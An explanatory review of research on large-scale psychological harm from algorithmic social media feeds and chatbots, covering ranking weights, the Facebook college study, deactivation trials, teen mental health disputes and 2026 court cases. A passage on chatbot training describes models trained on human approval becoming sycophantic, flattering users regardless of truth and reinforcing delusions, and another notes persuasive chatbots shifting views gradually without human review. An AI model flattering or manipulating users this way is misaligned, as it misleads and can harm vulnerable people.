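# Evidence on large-scale psychological harm from AI-driven social media and chatbots

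## What collective psychological harm means and how it is measured

Collective psychological harm is damage to people's mental health, to relations between groups or to shared knowledge, on a scale that matters for a whole population. Researchers now study it mainly in social media and chatbots. Nearly 5 billion people use social media (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025, *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*). Most large platforms show them an algorithmic feed, in which software sets the order of the posts, whereas a chronological feed shows the newest posts first. More than a billion people use chatbots such as ChatGPT, which are conversational programs built on large language models. Some people use a chatbot as a friend or partner, and companies such as Replika design companion chatbots for this purpose.

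Both technologies adapt to the reactions of their users, and much of the concern about them starts there.

### How feeds and chatbots adapt to their users

The software behind an algorithmic feed is a recommender system. It predicts which posts or videos a user will respond to and orders the feed accordingly. Platforms differ in the details, but the basic procedure, which the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* sets out at length, is much the same everywhere:

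1. The system gathers a pool of candidate posts. On X in 2023 the pool held about 1,500 posts per request, roughly half of them from accounts that the user followed.
2. A model estimates how likely this user is to like each candidate, reply to it, repost it and so on. The estimate rests on how similar users have reacted to similar posts.
3. A formula multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results.
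4. The system sorts the posts by this score and makes some adjustments, for instance to space out posts by the same author.

X has published its weights, which makes the third step easy to follow. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that the 2023 version multiplied the predicted chance of a reply by 13.5, of a repost by 1.0 and of a like by 0.5. A hypothetical post with a 2% chance of a reply, a 1% chance of a repost and a 10% chance of a like would score 0.27 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.33. A rival post with chances of 0.5%, 5% and 30% would score about 0.27 and appear lower. In August 2026 X published new weights, which cut the reply weight to 5.0. If the other two weights stayed the same, the first post would now score 0.16 and the second about 0.23, so they would change places even though neither the posts nor the user had changed.

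The documentation that X (2026) released in May lists fifteen user actions that the system predicts. Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights, so the system demotes some posts that users dislike, but only when they are likely to act on that dislike. The formula has no separate term for whether a post leaves its reader slightly sadder. Outsiders can check little beyond this because the published code omits the training data and the final model, as Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* points out.

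Platforms rank by engagement partly because they can measure it for every post, whereas nobody can trace the effect of one post on a user's life. Ranking by engagement is also profitable because it retains users. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) reports that in experiments, users of engagement-ranked feeds spend more time on the platform and are more likely to keep coming back than users of chronological feeds. Predictions of engagement are poor for any single post, as users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok, but over millions of users they are accurate enough to determine what spreads. Ranking on these predictions can also favour a type of content without engineers intending it. Among posts on X with the same total engagement, Li and Gao found that replies made up 33.0% of the replies, reposts and quotes on posts linking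 to low-credibility sources, against 46.4% for high-credibility sources. A formula that lets reposts and likes make up for missing replies should therefore help posts linking to low-credibility sources. This inference comes from a simulation, however, and Li and Gao's proposed correction did not identify posts whose individual claims were misleading.

Chatbots learn from their users' reactions differently. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast body of text, which makes it fluent but not yet a useful assistant. People then choose the better of two answers to the same question. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and they adjust the chatbot over many rounds so that its answers score higher. Some also use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks of ordinary users. Training also draws on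 written principles, ratings by other models and tasks with checkable answers. But because people tend to like answers that agree with them, a model trained on their approval can become sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with and flatters the user regardless of the truth. This can reinforce a user's delusional beliefs.

Chatbot conversations carry risks that social media feeds don't, and *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) describes three of them. A chatbot can adjust its approach to each reply, it can shift a person's views in small steps over a long exchange, and no human reviews the great majority of these conversations.

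### Three kinds of harm, and what makes them collective

The most familiar kind is harm to mental health. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) defines psychological harm broadly as emotional or mental suffering or distress, which includes both passing frustration and the onset or worsening of a mental illness. Severe cases include delusions or other psychotic symptoms linked to chatbot use. The press calls these "AI psychosis", which is a descriptive label and not a diagnosis.

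Relations between political groups can be harmed without anyone involved being unwell. Researchers usually measure this harm as affective polarisation, or dislike of the opposing political side. Surveys ask people to rate each side on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that affective polarisation only makes sense as a contrast between people's feelings towards their own side and their feelings towards the other.

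Collective psychological harm also includes damage to the public's ability to form accurate beliefs. Counting false beliefs measures only part of this damage, because how people reach their beliefs also matters. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts and sound reasons, from manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information. Manipulation can lead someone to a true belief and still damage their capacity to judge for themselves. Honest argument can also lead to harm, as when someone is reasonably persuaded that a meal is nutritious and gives it to a child without knowing the child is allergic to it.

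Any of these can become collective in at least three ways. Many people may each suffer slightly. A few may suffer severely: if one in 10,000 of a billion users has a crisis, 100,000 people are affected, though average wellbeing hardly changes. Or the damage may fall on something people share, such as trust, a common stock of facts or the habit of meeting friends in person. Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents…*, argue that when teenagers moved their social life online, those without accounts lost company too. They cite a 2023 study led by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn, in which American students wanted on average $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. If most others on campus would leave too, students would on average have paid to have everyone leave. A person's decision to stay on a platform is therefore poor evidence that it benefits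 the group.

People disagree about whether collective psychological harm belongs to "AI safety". Safety engineers assess risk by combining the likelihood and severity of harm, and by harm they have traditionally meant physical damage to people, property or the environment. In 2023 the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) took a much wider view, which included psychological impacts, manipulation and influence on democracy. Critics thought this made the word "safety" meaningless. The philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the declaration of that year's AI summit stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun".

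Fearnley and colleagues propose a middle position. They would include psychological harm in safety assessments but exclude systemic harms, such as the erosion of democratic norms, arguing that these unfold slowly, depend on politics and culture, and do not show up when engineers test a model's outputs. They consider psychological harm more tractable because engineers can take an undesired event, such as abusive output from a chatbot, map its causes and consequences, and add controls for both. The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 also provides a legal precedent by defining harm as "physical or psychological".

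The proposal is workable for a single user and a single product, but less so for the harms discussed here. It would leave out polarisation and the decay of shared knowledge. Even depression can spread through changes in social life that no test of one user's session would reveal. It is fair to assign a harm to someone other than the safety engineer because it is hard to measure, but that difficulty does not make the harm smaller.

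### What each kind of evidence can and cannot detect

Surveys are cheap, cover whole countries and can record feelings that leave no other trace. Haidt and Rausch, who openly present "the case for the prosecution", cite a survey of 10,904 British 14-year-olds. Those who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet criteria for depression as those who spent less than one. This figure cannot show whether social media use led to depression, depression led to the use, or something else, such as trouble at home, led to both. Following the same people over time helps establish which came first but does not rule out a separate cause of both.

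A randomised experiment assigns people to conditions by chance, so later differences between the groups can be attributed to the condition. Most experiments on social media test what happens to individuals who leave a platform, or see a different feed, for some weeks while everyone around them carries on as before. They don't measure the platform's effect on society over fifteen years. Bak-Coleman and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language app. Long-time users who stop practising for a week will still speak the language, but that doesn't mean the app taught them nothing. Short trials can even suggest the opposite of the long-term effect, as when smokers who have just quit become irritable and gain weight.

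The most difficult problem is spillover, where a treatment affects people who did not receive it. If a new feed makes its users 4 points more hostile to the other party, and they make their friends in the control group 1 point more hostile, the measured difference will be 3 points. If the feed also leads politicians to campaign more angrily, both groups hear the angrier campaign, and its effect cancels out of the comparison.

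A voting experiment on Facebook shows how much can be missed by measuring only direct effects. Some American users received a message that let them tell others they had voted and see how many had done the same. The message directly produced about 60,000 additional votes. The researchers found a further 280,000 among these users' friends, making the total more than five times the direct effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues conclude that spillovers and related problems probably bias experiments towards small effects. That is plausible for contagious behaviour, but it does not always hold, since they acknowledge that social feedback can also dampen or reverse an effect.

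Researchers can design experiments to limit spillovers. In the comment-section experiment in *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), software hid each new comment from other users as soon as it appeared, so that nobody could alter the mix of opinions that others saw. This protects the comparison but makes the comment section less natural. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) describes how the Chinese video platform Kuaishou assigns whole clusters of closely connected users to the same condition. This keeps most influence between friends inside one group, but it cannot contain effects that spread through national politics or the press.

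Natural experiments come closer to measuring collective harm. They compare people affected by a change outside the researchers' control with people who were not, for example when high-speed internet arrives in one region years before the next. Because entire communities change at once, the comparison includes the effects people have on each other. Haidt and Rausch point to studies of this type in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States, all of which found worse mental health after the change. But broadband brings more than social media. The one contrary study they found, on the United States from 2000 to 2008, reported better health and fewer suicides, which its authors attributed mainly to stronger local economies. The Happier Lives Institute (2026) also observed that most of the evidence in the *World Happiness Report 2026* is either correlational or about internet use in general.

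Company logs record what people did rather than what they remember doing. The Knight First Amendment Institute estimates that someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day leaves a record of more than half a million videos in four years. Logs are also large enough to reveal rare events. But they cover only activity on the platform, they contain only what the company chose to count, and the company decides who can see them. In 2022, Snapchat received about 10,000 reports a month of sextortion, or blackmail with sexual images, which one employee called the tip of the iceberg.

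Health records, such as hospital diagnoses and death certificates, document serious outcomes without relying on questionnaires. However, they miss people who never seek help, recorded rates change when doctors change how they diagnose, and the records seldom include information about the use of social media feeds or chatbots.

Because there are so many imperfect sources, a report's conclusions can depend on which studies it includes. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared three prominent reports on social media and adolescent mental health. The reports cited similar types of research, but less than 1% of their sources overlapped.

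### From a small average to a number of people

Researchers express effects in standard deviations (SD) so that results from different scales can be compared. A shift of 0.1 SD is too small for a doctor to notice in one patient. Its importance for a population depends on how many people are close to a clinical threshold.

Suppose that scores on a symptom questionnaire follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that 10% of people exceed the clinical cut-off. The cut-off is then 1.28 standard deviations (SD) above the average. If everyone's score rises by 0.05 SD, the cut-off is 1.23 SD above the new average, and about 10.9% of people exceed it. In a population of 100 million, that means about 900,000 more people above the cut-off.

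The estimate of 900,000 more people above the cut-off depends on several assumptions. The bell curve must fit well near the cut-off, which it often does not for real symptom scores because many people report no symptoms at all. The 0.05 SD must be a true causal effect, apply to all 100 million people, and last. Most importantly, everyone must move by the same amount. If the average rises by 0.05 SD because a random 5% of people get worse by a full SD, the share above the cut-off reaches about 11.5%, or nearly 1.5 million more people. If the average rises by the same amount because only people with below-average symptoms get worse, by 0.1 SD each, nobody crosses the cut-off. Under a uniform shift, the 900,000 were all just below the cut-off before, so the estimate does not mean that 900,000 healthy people became ill.

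Haidt and Rausch make a bolder calculation of the same type. In trials, cutting down on social media improved wellbeing by about 0.22 SD on average. Applying this to a wellbeing scale with an average of 51, an SD of 7 and a cut-off of 41 for probable depression, they estimate that two weeks of reduced use by young adults could lower the prevalence of clinical depression by roughly a third. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that a short-term change among trial participants would apply uniformly across a whole population, and it treats a low wellbeing score as a diagnosis. International differences are another reason for caution. Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026) note in the *Executive summary* of the World Happiness Report that outside North America and Western Europe, young people's happiness has not fallen relative to that of adults, although social media is equally prevalent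 there.

Whether an effect accumulates or fades can matter more than its initial size. If a shift of 0.05 SD fades within a month, most of the extra cases disappear too. If the same shift recurred every year for ten years without fading, the total would be 0.5 SD, and the share of people beyond the cut-off would rise from 10% to nearly 22%. Whether effects add up this way has to be tested, because people adapt and there may be a limit to how far a harm can grow. Assessing any case therefore requires knowing how large the effect is per person, how many people it reaches, and whether it accumulates or fades.

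## Facebook's arrival at American colleges and the dispute over teenagers

Facebook opened to American colleges in stages, which gave economists a rare chance to study what happens when whole communities join a social network at once. It started at Harvard in February 2004 and accepted only people with an email address from a college on its list. The list passed 800 colleges in 2005, according to *Assembling thefacebook* (Jacobs, Way and colleagues, 2015), and in September 2006 Facebook admitted everyone over 13. For about a year and a half, only some colleges had Facebook.

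### What happened to students' mental health

In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) combined the dates on which Facebook reached 775 colleges with responses to the National College Health Assessment, a survey that colleges can give their students twice a year. They reconstructed most of the dates from archived copies of Facebook's front page. The survey covers symptoms such as hopelessness, exhaustion and anxiety, as well as diagnoses and treatment for depression, and they had more than 430,000 responses from 2000 to 2008. The economists merged these answers into a single index of poor mental health.

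The survey did not ask about social media, so the study counted students as exposed if their college had Facebook when they answered. This is a reasonable approximation, because by September 2005 there were 86 Facebook users for every 100 undergraduates at the first 100 colleges. The estimate also includes some spillover onto students who never joined but whose friends did.

The comparison is known as difference-in-differences. Suppose the index rises by 0.10 SD at a college that gets Facebook and by 0.02 SD over the same period at a college that is still waiting. The estimated effect is then 0.08 SD. Subtracting in this way removes permanent differences between the colleges, as well as any national change that affects both equally. With many colleges and survey waves, the same idea becomes a regression:

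poor mental health = college effect + survey-wave effect + β × Facebook + student characteristics + error

"Facebook" is 1 if the college had access and 0 if it did not, so β is the effect of Facebook's arrival. The estimate is causal only if the colleges had parallel trends, meaning that they would all have changed by the same amount without Facebook.

Braghieri and colleagues estimated that Facebook's arrival at a college worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.15. That is roughly 22% of the effect of losing a job. They calculated that an effect of this size would raise the share of students with depression, as defined by a standard questionnaire, from 25% to about 27%. Symptoms of depression and anxiety increased most, while anorexia and bulimia hardly changed. They also estimated that Facebook could explain 24%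 of the rise in severe depression among students between 2000 and 2019. This last estimate is much less reliable because it depends on assuming that usage and effects stayed the same for well over a decade and that the effects did not build up over time.

Their own data suggest that the effects did build up, at least over the two and a half years covered, since students with longer access reported worse mental health. Five semesters of access raised the probability of being in therapy for depression by around 50% and of a recent diagnosis by around 32%, both from a low starting point.

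The effect also differed widely between students. The economists used characteristics such as age, sex and race to predict each student's susceptibility to mental illness, and symptoms tended to increase more among those at higher risk. In the most susceptible fifth, use of depression services (diagnoses, therapy and antidepressants) rose by 0.063 SD, four times as much as in the least susceptible fifth. There were signs of a larger effect on women than on men. This uneven increase may therefore have produced more new cases than a uniform increase with the same small average.

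Braghieri and colleagues think the main cause was unfavourable social comparison, in which students saw flattering pictures of their classmates' lives and felt worse about their own. They found larger effects among students who lived off campus, and so missed more of its social life, and among students with credit card debt. Facebook's arrival also raised students' estimates of how much their classmates drank, although reported drinking rose much less. These estimates became no more accurate, and on one measure they became less accurate. However, nobody asked the students whether they felt inferior, and people who live off campus or owe money may be vulnerable to Facebook for other reasons. The rival explanation, that Facebook distracted students, has less support. The share of students who called the internet or computer games a problem rose by about 5%, which could easily be due to chance.

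After Facebook arrived, students did not skip fewer of the sensitive questions or report other stigmatised experiences more often. Both changes would be expected if Facebook had instead made students more willing to admit to problems they already had.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

The most detailed criticism comes from Dean Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*. Eckles, who used to work for Facebook, calls the design promising but doubts that the trends were parallel. To protect the colleges' privacy, the survey's owners revealed only the semester each one got Facebook, which left four groups to compare. The first consisted largely of elite universities such as Harvard, and the last included many community colleges. Students in the first group already had worse mental health before Facebook existed, by about as much as the effect the study attributes to Facebook.

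Such a starting gap can make it look as if there is an effect when there is none. If 20% of students at one college are depressed and 10% at another, and depression grows by a tenth everywhere, the figures become 22% and 11%. A difference-in-differences estimate would then show an effect of 1 percentage point even if Facebook had done no harm. When the economists left out the first group, their estimate fell from 0.085 to 0.059 SD and was no longer statistically significant. Leaving out the last group also made it non-significant.

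The economists replied to Eckles that the first group contained more vulnerable students with longer exposure, so they would expect removing it to lower the average. Eckles answered that greater vulnerability is a reason to expect a different trend. The economists have better evidence elsewhere in their paper. They found no sign that the groups were diverging before Facebook arrived, although the margins of error were wide. They also compared students at the same college at the same time. In early 2006, a first-year at Harvard had had Facebook for one semester and a final-year student for more than three. This comparison does not assume that different colleges follow parallel trends, and it also linked longer access to worse mental health. Together, the results make some harm likely, but its size is uncertain.

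The study measures the effects of a social network's arrival and provides very little evidence about AI. Facebook introduced its News Feed in September 2006, and ranking by machine learning came later. Before that, users mostly visited each other's profiles, and no recommender system chose what they saw. The data run to spring 2008, but nearly all American colleges had Facebook by the end of 2005, so no real comparison group remained when the feed appeared.

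Braghieri and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot identify the effect of a ranked feed. They suspect that it increases the harm, because it shows users more relevant material about people they know, and smartphones deliver it at any hour. But they note that a bigger network might also reduce the harm by letting users compare themselves with a wider and more varied group than their classmates. It would be a mistake to attribute the 0.085 SD effect to an algorithm. If social comparison caused the harm, switching to a chronological feed would not necessarily remove it.

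### Small correlations and large claims

College students in 2005 are also a poor guide to 13-year-olds today, the younger group researchers have argued about most. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge believe social media is a major cause of the decline in teenagers' mental health since the early 2010s. They point out that heavy users, especially girls, have worse mental health, and they cite natural experiments like the one with Facebook.

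Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski challenged the size of the link in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019). Researchers using the same large surveys could reach very different conclusions depending on which questions they picked and what they controlled for, so Orben and Przybylski ran thousands of defensible analyses on data from 355,358 adolescents in Britain and the United States and examined the full range of results. Digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing. In a comparison that became famous, regularly eating potatoes had almost as negative an association with wellbeing.

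Twenge, Haidt and colleagues responded in *Specification curve analysis shows that social media use is linked to poor mental health, especially among girls* (2022). They objected that Orben and Przybylski had combined social media with television and other screen use, and girls with boys. They also thought some of the control variables removed part of the effect. When they analysed girls' social media use separately, a 1 SD increase in use was associated with a 0.11 to 0.24 SD decrease in mental health.

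Much of this dispute is about how to describe similar numbers. An association that explains 0.4% of the variation has a correlation of about 0.06. Suppose that use and symptoms both follow bell curves and that 10% of teenagers are depressed. With a correlation of 0.06, about 9% of light users (1 SD below the average) and 12% of very heavy users (2 SD above it) would be depressed. With a correlation of 0.2, the figures would be about 6.5% and 18%. Social media use would then explain only 4% of the variation, yet very heavy users would be nearly three times as likely as light users to be depressed. The doubled risk that Haidt and Rausch cite for British 14-year-olds is therefore compatible with a correlation that seems trivial.

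Neither correlation shows causation, an objection the psychologist Candice Odgers raised in a 2024 *Nature* review of Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*. She argued that where studies find associations over time, they suggest that young people who already have mental health problems use social media more, or differently. Heffer and colleagues (2019) had found this pattern in Canadian girls. The girls' depressive symptoms predicted later social media use, but their use did not predict later symptoms.

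### Newer studies and the age of first use

Two large studies have since followed young people for several years and compared each of them with their own average, which removes stable differences between families, such as income. Their results conflict. Nagata and colleagues, in *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (2025), tracked nearly 12,000 American children from the age of 9 or 10. When children used social media more than usual for them, their depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, with standardised effects of 0.07 and 0.09. Symptoms did not predict later use, the opposite of what one would expect from Odgers's account.

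In January 2026, however, a University of Manchester team led by Qiqi Cheng announced results from a study that followed about 25,000 English pupils aged 11 to 14 for three school years. Heavier social media use did not predict later symptoms of anxiety or depression in girls or boys. Both teams relied on the children's own reports of their use, and neither could rule out events that change use and mood together, such as bullying or the loss of a friend. The American result weakens the claim that distress explains the whole association, but the English result leaves the question unsettled.

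Age could explain part of the disagreement, if social media does more harm at some stages of development than at others. Orben, Przybylski and colleagues reported evidence for this in *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* (2022). In British data, heavier use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later for girls aged 11 to 13, for boys aged 14 and 15, and for both sexes at 19. Lower life satisfaction also predicted heavier use afterwards, so each seems to influence the other.

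More recently, Thiagarajan, Newson and Swaminathan (2025), in *Protecting the Developing Mind in a Digital Age*, used an online survey of more than 100,000 people aged 18 to 24 to study the age at which they got their first smartphone. Of the women who got one at 5 or 6, 48% reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 28% of those who got one at 13. Early access to social media accounted for a large part of the association. But the participants were volunteers who had to remember their childhood, and parents who give a phone to a 5-year-old probably differ from other parents in many ways.

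*Smartphone Ownership, Age of Smartphone Acquisition, and Health Outcomes in Early Adolescence* (Barzilay et al., 2025) used better data, collected as the children grew up. Among more than 10,000 American 12-year-olds, those with a smartphone had about 30% higher odds of depression. Among children who still had no smartphone at 12, those who got one during the following year had worse mental health at 13 than those who did not, even after adjusting for their earlier mental health. This second comparison is more careful, but families still chose when to buy the phone, and owning a phone is not the same as using social media.

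More surveys of this kind are unlikely to end the dispute. A trial in which a few teenagers quit and feel no better would not refute Haidt's account, which concerns whole groups, because their friends would still be online. Stronger evidence against it would come from a country where most teenagers left social media for years and their mental health did not improve relative to similar countries. Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on major platforms since December 2025 and could provide such a test if the ban reduces use.

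If an experiment on entire peer groups produced clear and lasting gains, it would seriously weaken the sceptics' position. Orben co-leads a trial in Bradford, England, designed to test this. It limits social media for whole school year groups, so that friends cut down together. The next section covers trials in which individual adults stop using social media, and Meta's own internal study of this.

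### The verdicts of 2026

Two American juries ruled against social media companies while researchers still disagreed. MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026) reported that on 24 March 2026 a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to pay $375 million for misrepresenting the safety of its platforms. The next day, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their apps and awarded $6 million to a young woman known as Kaley.

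In June the judge rejected Meta and Google's requests to overturn the Los Angeles verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Both companies appealed in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026), so the verdict is not final.

The first Los Angeles trial was meant to begin a series of test cases, chosen from thousands of lawsuits to show how juries might respond. But the next two plaintiffs settled or dropped their claims, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026). A second trial in Los Angeles began in late October with two teenagers, who said they had started using YouTube as early as age 3. Meta settled with both, and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, followed on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026).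 No other Los Angeles jury had reached a verdict by then.

The jury in Kaley's case had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in the harm to one person. Such a verdict doesn't show how much social media affects teenagers on average. If a product seriously harmed a few users and did nothing to the rest, a plaintiff could rightly win even though surveys found no effect. If it slightly worsened every user's mental health, it could cause many extra cases of depression, yet hardly any individual could prove that theirs was one of them. Plaintiffs are also a highly selected group, so even thousands of well-founded lawsuits would not show how many of the many millions of young users were harmed or how many benefited.

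The sums of money are also a poor measure of the average harm to teenagers. The New Mexico jury counted 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each. Because the total depends on the number of violations, it would be the same whether the average teenager's symptoms had risen by 0.01 or 0.5 standard deviations.

A later ruling in the same case comes closer to a finding about a population. In August a New Mexico judge held that Meta had created a public nuisance, as ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) reported. The judge found that endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and content recommendations had helped make depression, anxiety, eating disorders and self-harm more common among young people and had added to their risk of suicide. This finding concerns AI more directly than the college study does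 because it covers recommendations. But the judge was deciding whether Meta was responsible, and did not need to estimate how many cases each feature caused. The $567 million that Meta must pay reflects the cost of remedies, including $420 million for treatment. Meta has said it will appeal.

Later in August Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years to settle the claims of 48 states, and to introduce default time limits and disable "like" counts for teenagers. Ortutay, Chan and Huamani report in *META REACHES $18B SETTLEMENT WITH STATES* that the deal, which still needed court approval, ended a federal trial in its second week, before a verdict. The trial might have tested the scientific evidence on teenagers across several states.

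## What happens when people stop using social media

Researchers can test directly whether social media makes people unhappy by paying some of them to stop using it. They have run more than thirty trials like this, most of them small and short. Two American trials, both timed to an election, have been the most influential.

### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, ran the earlier trial in the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. They paid 580 randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts and compared them with 1,081 others. Those who left spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. Their wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations. After the trial, they used Facebook less than they had before it and asked for less money to give it up again.

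Two of the economists then worked with Meta on a far larger trial before the 2020 presidential election. Meta placed invitations at the top of users' feeds, and anyone willing to leave the platform for $25 a week could join. The final sample was 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all of whom spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. A random 27% received $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election. The others received $25 to stay off it for only the first of those weeks, so the comparison measures the effect of five extra weeks away. Both groups knew the study was about deactivation because everyone had to leave for at least a week, which made it less likely that one group would report feeling better just to please the researchers.

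Participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, and the economists combined the answers into one index. On a typical day, 15 to 20% of the people who had agreed to stay away used the platform anyway, compared with about 90% of the control group. To correct for this, the economists in effect divided the difference between the groups' index scores by the share of use that the payment had removed. For Facebook that share was 87%, so a raw difference of roughly 0.052 SD becomes 0.052 / 0.87 = 0.060 SD for someone who stays off completely.

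*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports that deactivating Facebook improved users' emotional state by 0.060 SD, with a margin of error of about 0.03 either way. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041 SD, which was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the 61 outcomes tested. On average, the shift on each question is equivalent to about 4 people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Facebook effect is about a fifth as large as the effect of a typical psychological intervention, such as a course of mindfulness or cognitive behavioural therapy. It is also somewhat smaller than the 0.085 SD that Braghieri and colleagues estimated for Facebook's arrival at colleges.

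The effect of stopping Facebook use came mainly from people over 35. The effect of stopping Instagram use came mainly from women aged 18 to 24, who improved by 0.111 SD, while no other group showed a clear change. The Instagram result fits the common worry about young women, but the economists had not registered these comparisons in advance, so another trial would need to confirm them.

Software on some participants' phones recorded their app use. People who left Facebook used it 37 minutes less per day, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. People who left Instagram replaced all of that time with other apps. TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat and Twitter each gained a few minutes. The trial therefore compares Facebook or Instagram with what people used or did instead, much of which also came from a recommender system. It would largely miss an effect common to all algorithmic feeds.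 The 2018 trial suggested a larger shift to offline activities, but it relied on what people remembered doing.

The sample also has limits. Fewer than 1% of those invited completed the experiment, and nobody who valued Facebook at more than $25 a week took part. Weighting the sample to resemble other users corrects for differences in age or political party, but not for an unmeasured willingness to leave Facebook.

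Allcott and colleagues also checked what they would have concluded without random assignment, using methods common in survey research. Comparing heavy with light users gave misleading answers, and so did following the same people over time. The errors went in both directions, and some estimates had the wrong sign. Although the participants were adults, this is a reason to distrust the large surveys of American and English children used by both sides in the dispute over teenagers.

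### The effects on news knowledge and politics

People who leave Facebook lose a source of news. In 2018 their scores on a current events test fell by 0.19 SD, about twice their gain in wellbeing. Their political views also became less polarised, by 0.16 SD on an index combining several measures. Most of that change was in their opinions on policy and the slant of the news they saw. Affective polarisation did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

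The 2020 trial had enough participants to detect much smaller changes. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports that six weeks off either platform had effects close to zero on affective polarisation, polarised policy views, trust in the election and turnout. People were less politically active, mainly because they posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions online. Overall knowledge did not change significantly. Secondary analyses suggested that people who left Facebook knew less general news but may also have believed less of the misinformation circulating online. They may have been slightly less likely to vote for Donald Trump, though this result missed the threshold the researchers had set beforehand.

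Matthew Gentzkow, who co-led both trials, suggests in SIEPR's *Facebook went away. Political divides didn't budge* that voters hear so much about politics in a presidential year that Facebook adds little. That could explain why policy views moved in 2018 and not in 2020. A simpler possibility is that the 2018 trial, which was smaller, overestimated the effect. Neither trial found a clear change in dislike of the other party.

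Kevin Arceneaux and colleagues paid Facebook users to leave the platform before the 2022 French presidential election. Their paper, *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, reports that those who left had slightly higher wellbeing but knew less about the news, and that polarisation did not change overall. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, Nejla Asimovic and colleagues (2021) found that people who left Facebook felt more negative about other ethnic groups, especially in places with little ethnic mixing, where Facebook may have been a rare point of contact between groups.

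None of these trials can detect effects that reach both the people who quit and those who don't, such as a change in how parties campaign or what newspapers cover. A result near zero therefore shows that leaving Facebook for a few weeks does not undo a person's hostility, but it is much weaker evidence about whether Facebook helped create that hostility over the previous decade.

### Meta's Project Mercury

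Meta also ran its own deactivation study in 2020 but never published it. The study became public in November 2025, when court filings in a lawsuit by American school districts quoted Meta's internal documents. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen under the code name Project Mercury. They found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

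The school districts allege that Meta then called off further work and told staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results. One employee said that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Tech Newsday's *Meta accused of burying internal study* reports that another employee compared Meta's silence to that of tobacco companies that knew cigarettes were harmful. The lawsuit also accuses Meta of lying to Congress about what it knew.

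Meta replied that it had stopped the study because the method was flawed. According to Fast Company, its spokesman Andy Stone said the researchers had failed to overcome "expectation effects", in which people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it. In his view, their improvement showed nothing about Facebook's actual effect.

The objection is serious, since there is no placebo for leaving Facebook, but it applies to almost every trial of this kind. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* warns that telling a control group to use social media as usual may not rule the problem out, and its researchers gave their control group an alternative activity. The election trial made its control group leave for a week, which is also a partial remedy. A company that doubted its first result could have run a better study using either method.

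Project Mercury is weaker evidence about the size of the harm than the headlines suggested, because the public filings contain no effect sizes to compare with the 0.060 SD from the election trial. Its results point in the same direction as published research, including the election trial itself, in which outside academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication. The drop in social comparison also fits Braghieri and colleagues' explanation of what happened at the colleges. The documents are more useful as evidence of what Meta knew, and of how much public knowledge depends on a company's willingness to publish.

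### Why reviews of the trials disagree

In 2024 the psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments and found that using less social media had an average benefit of about 0.09 standard deviations, which he could not distinguish from zero. He concluded that the experiments did not support the claim that social media harms mental health. Haidt and Rausch objected that he had averaged trials of very different lengths. Someone who gives up social media for a day may mostly experience withdrawal, but three weeks is enough time to get past it. When they separated the trials by length, people tended to feel worse in the short ones and felt better in the longer ones. Johannes Thrul and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 reanalysis that divided the trials at one week.

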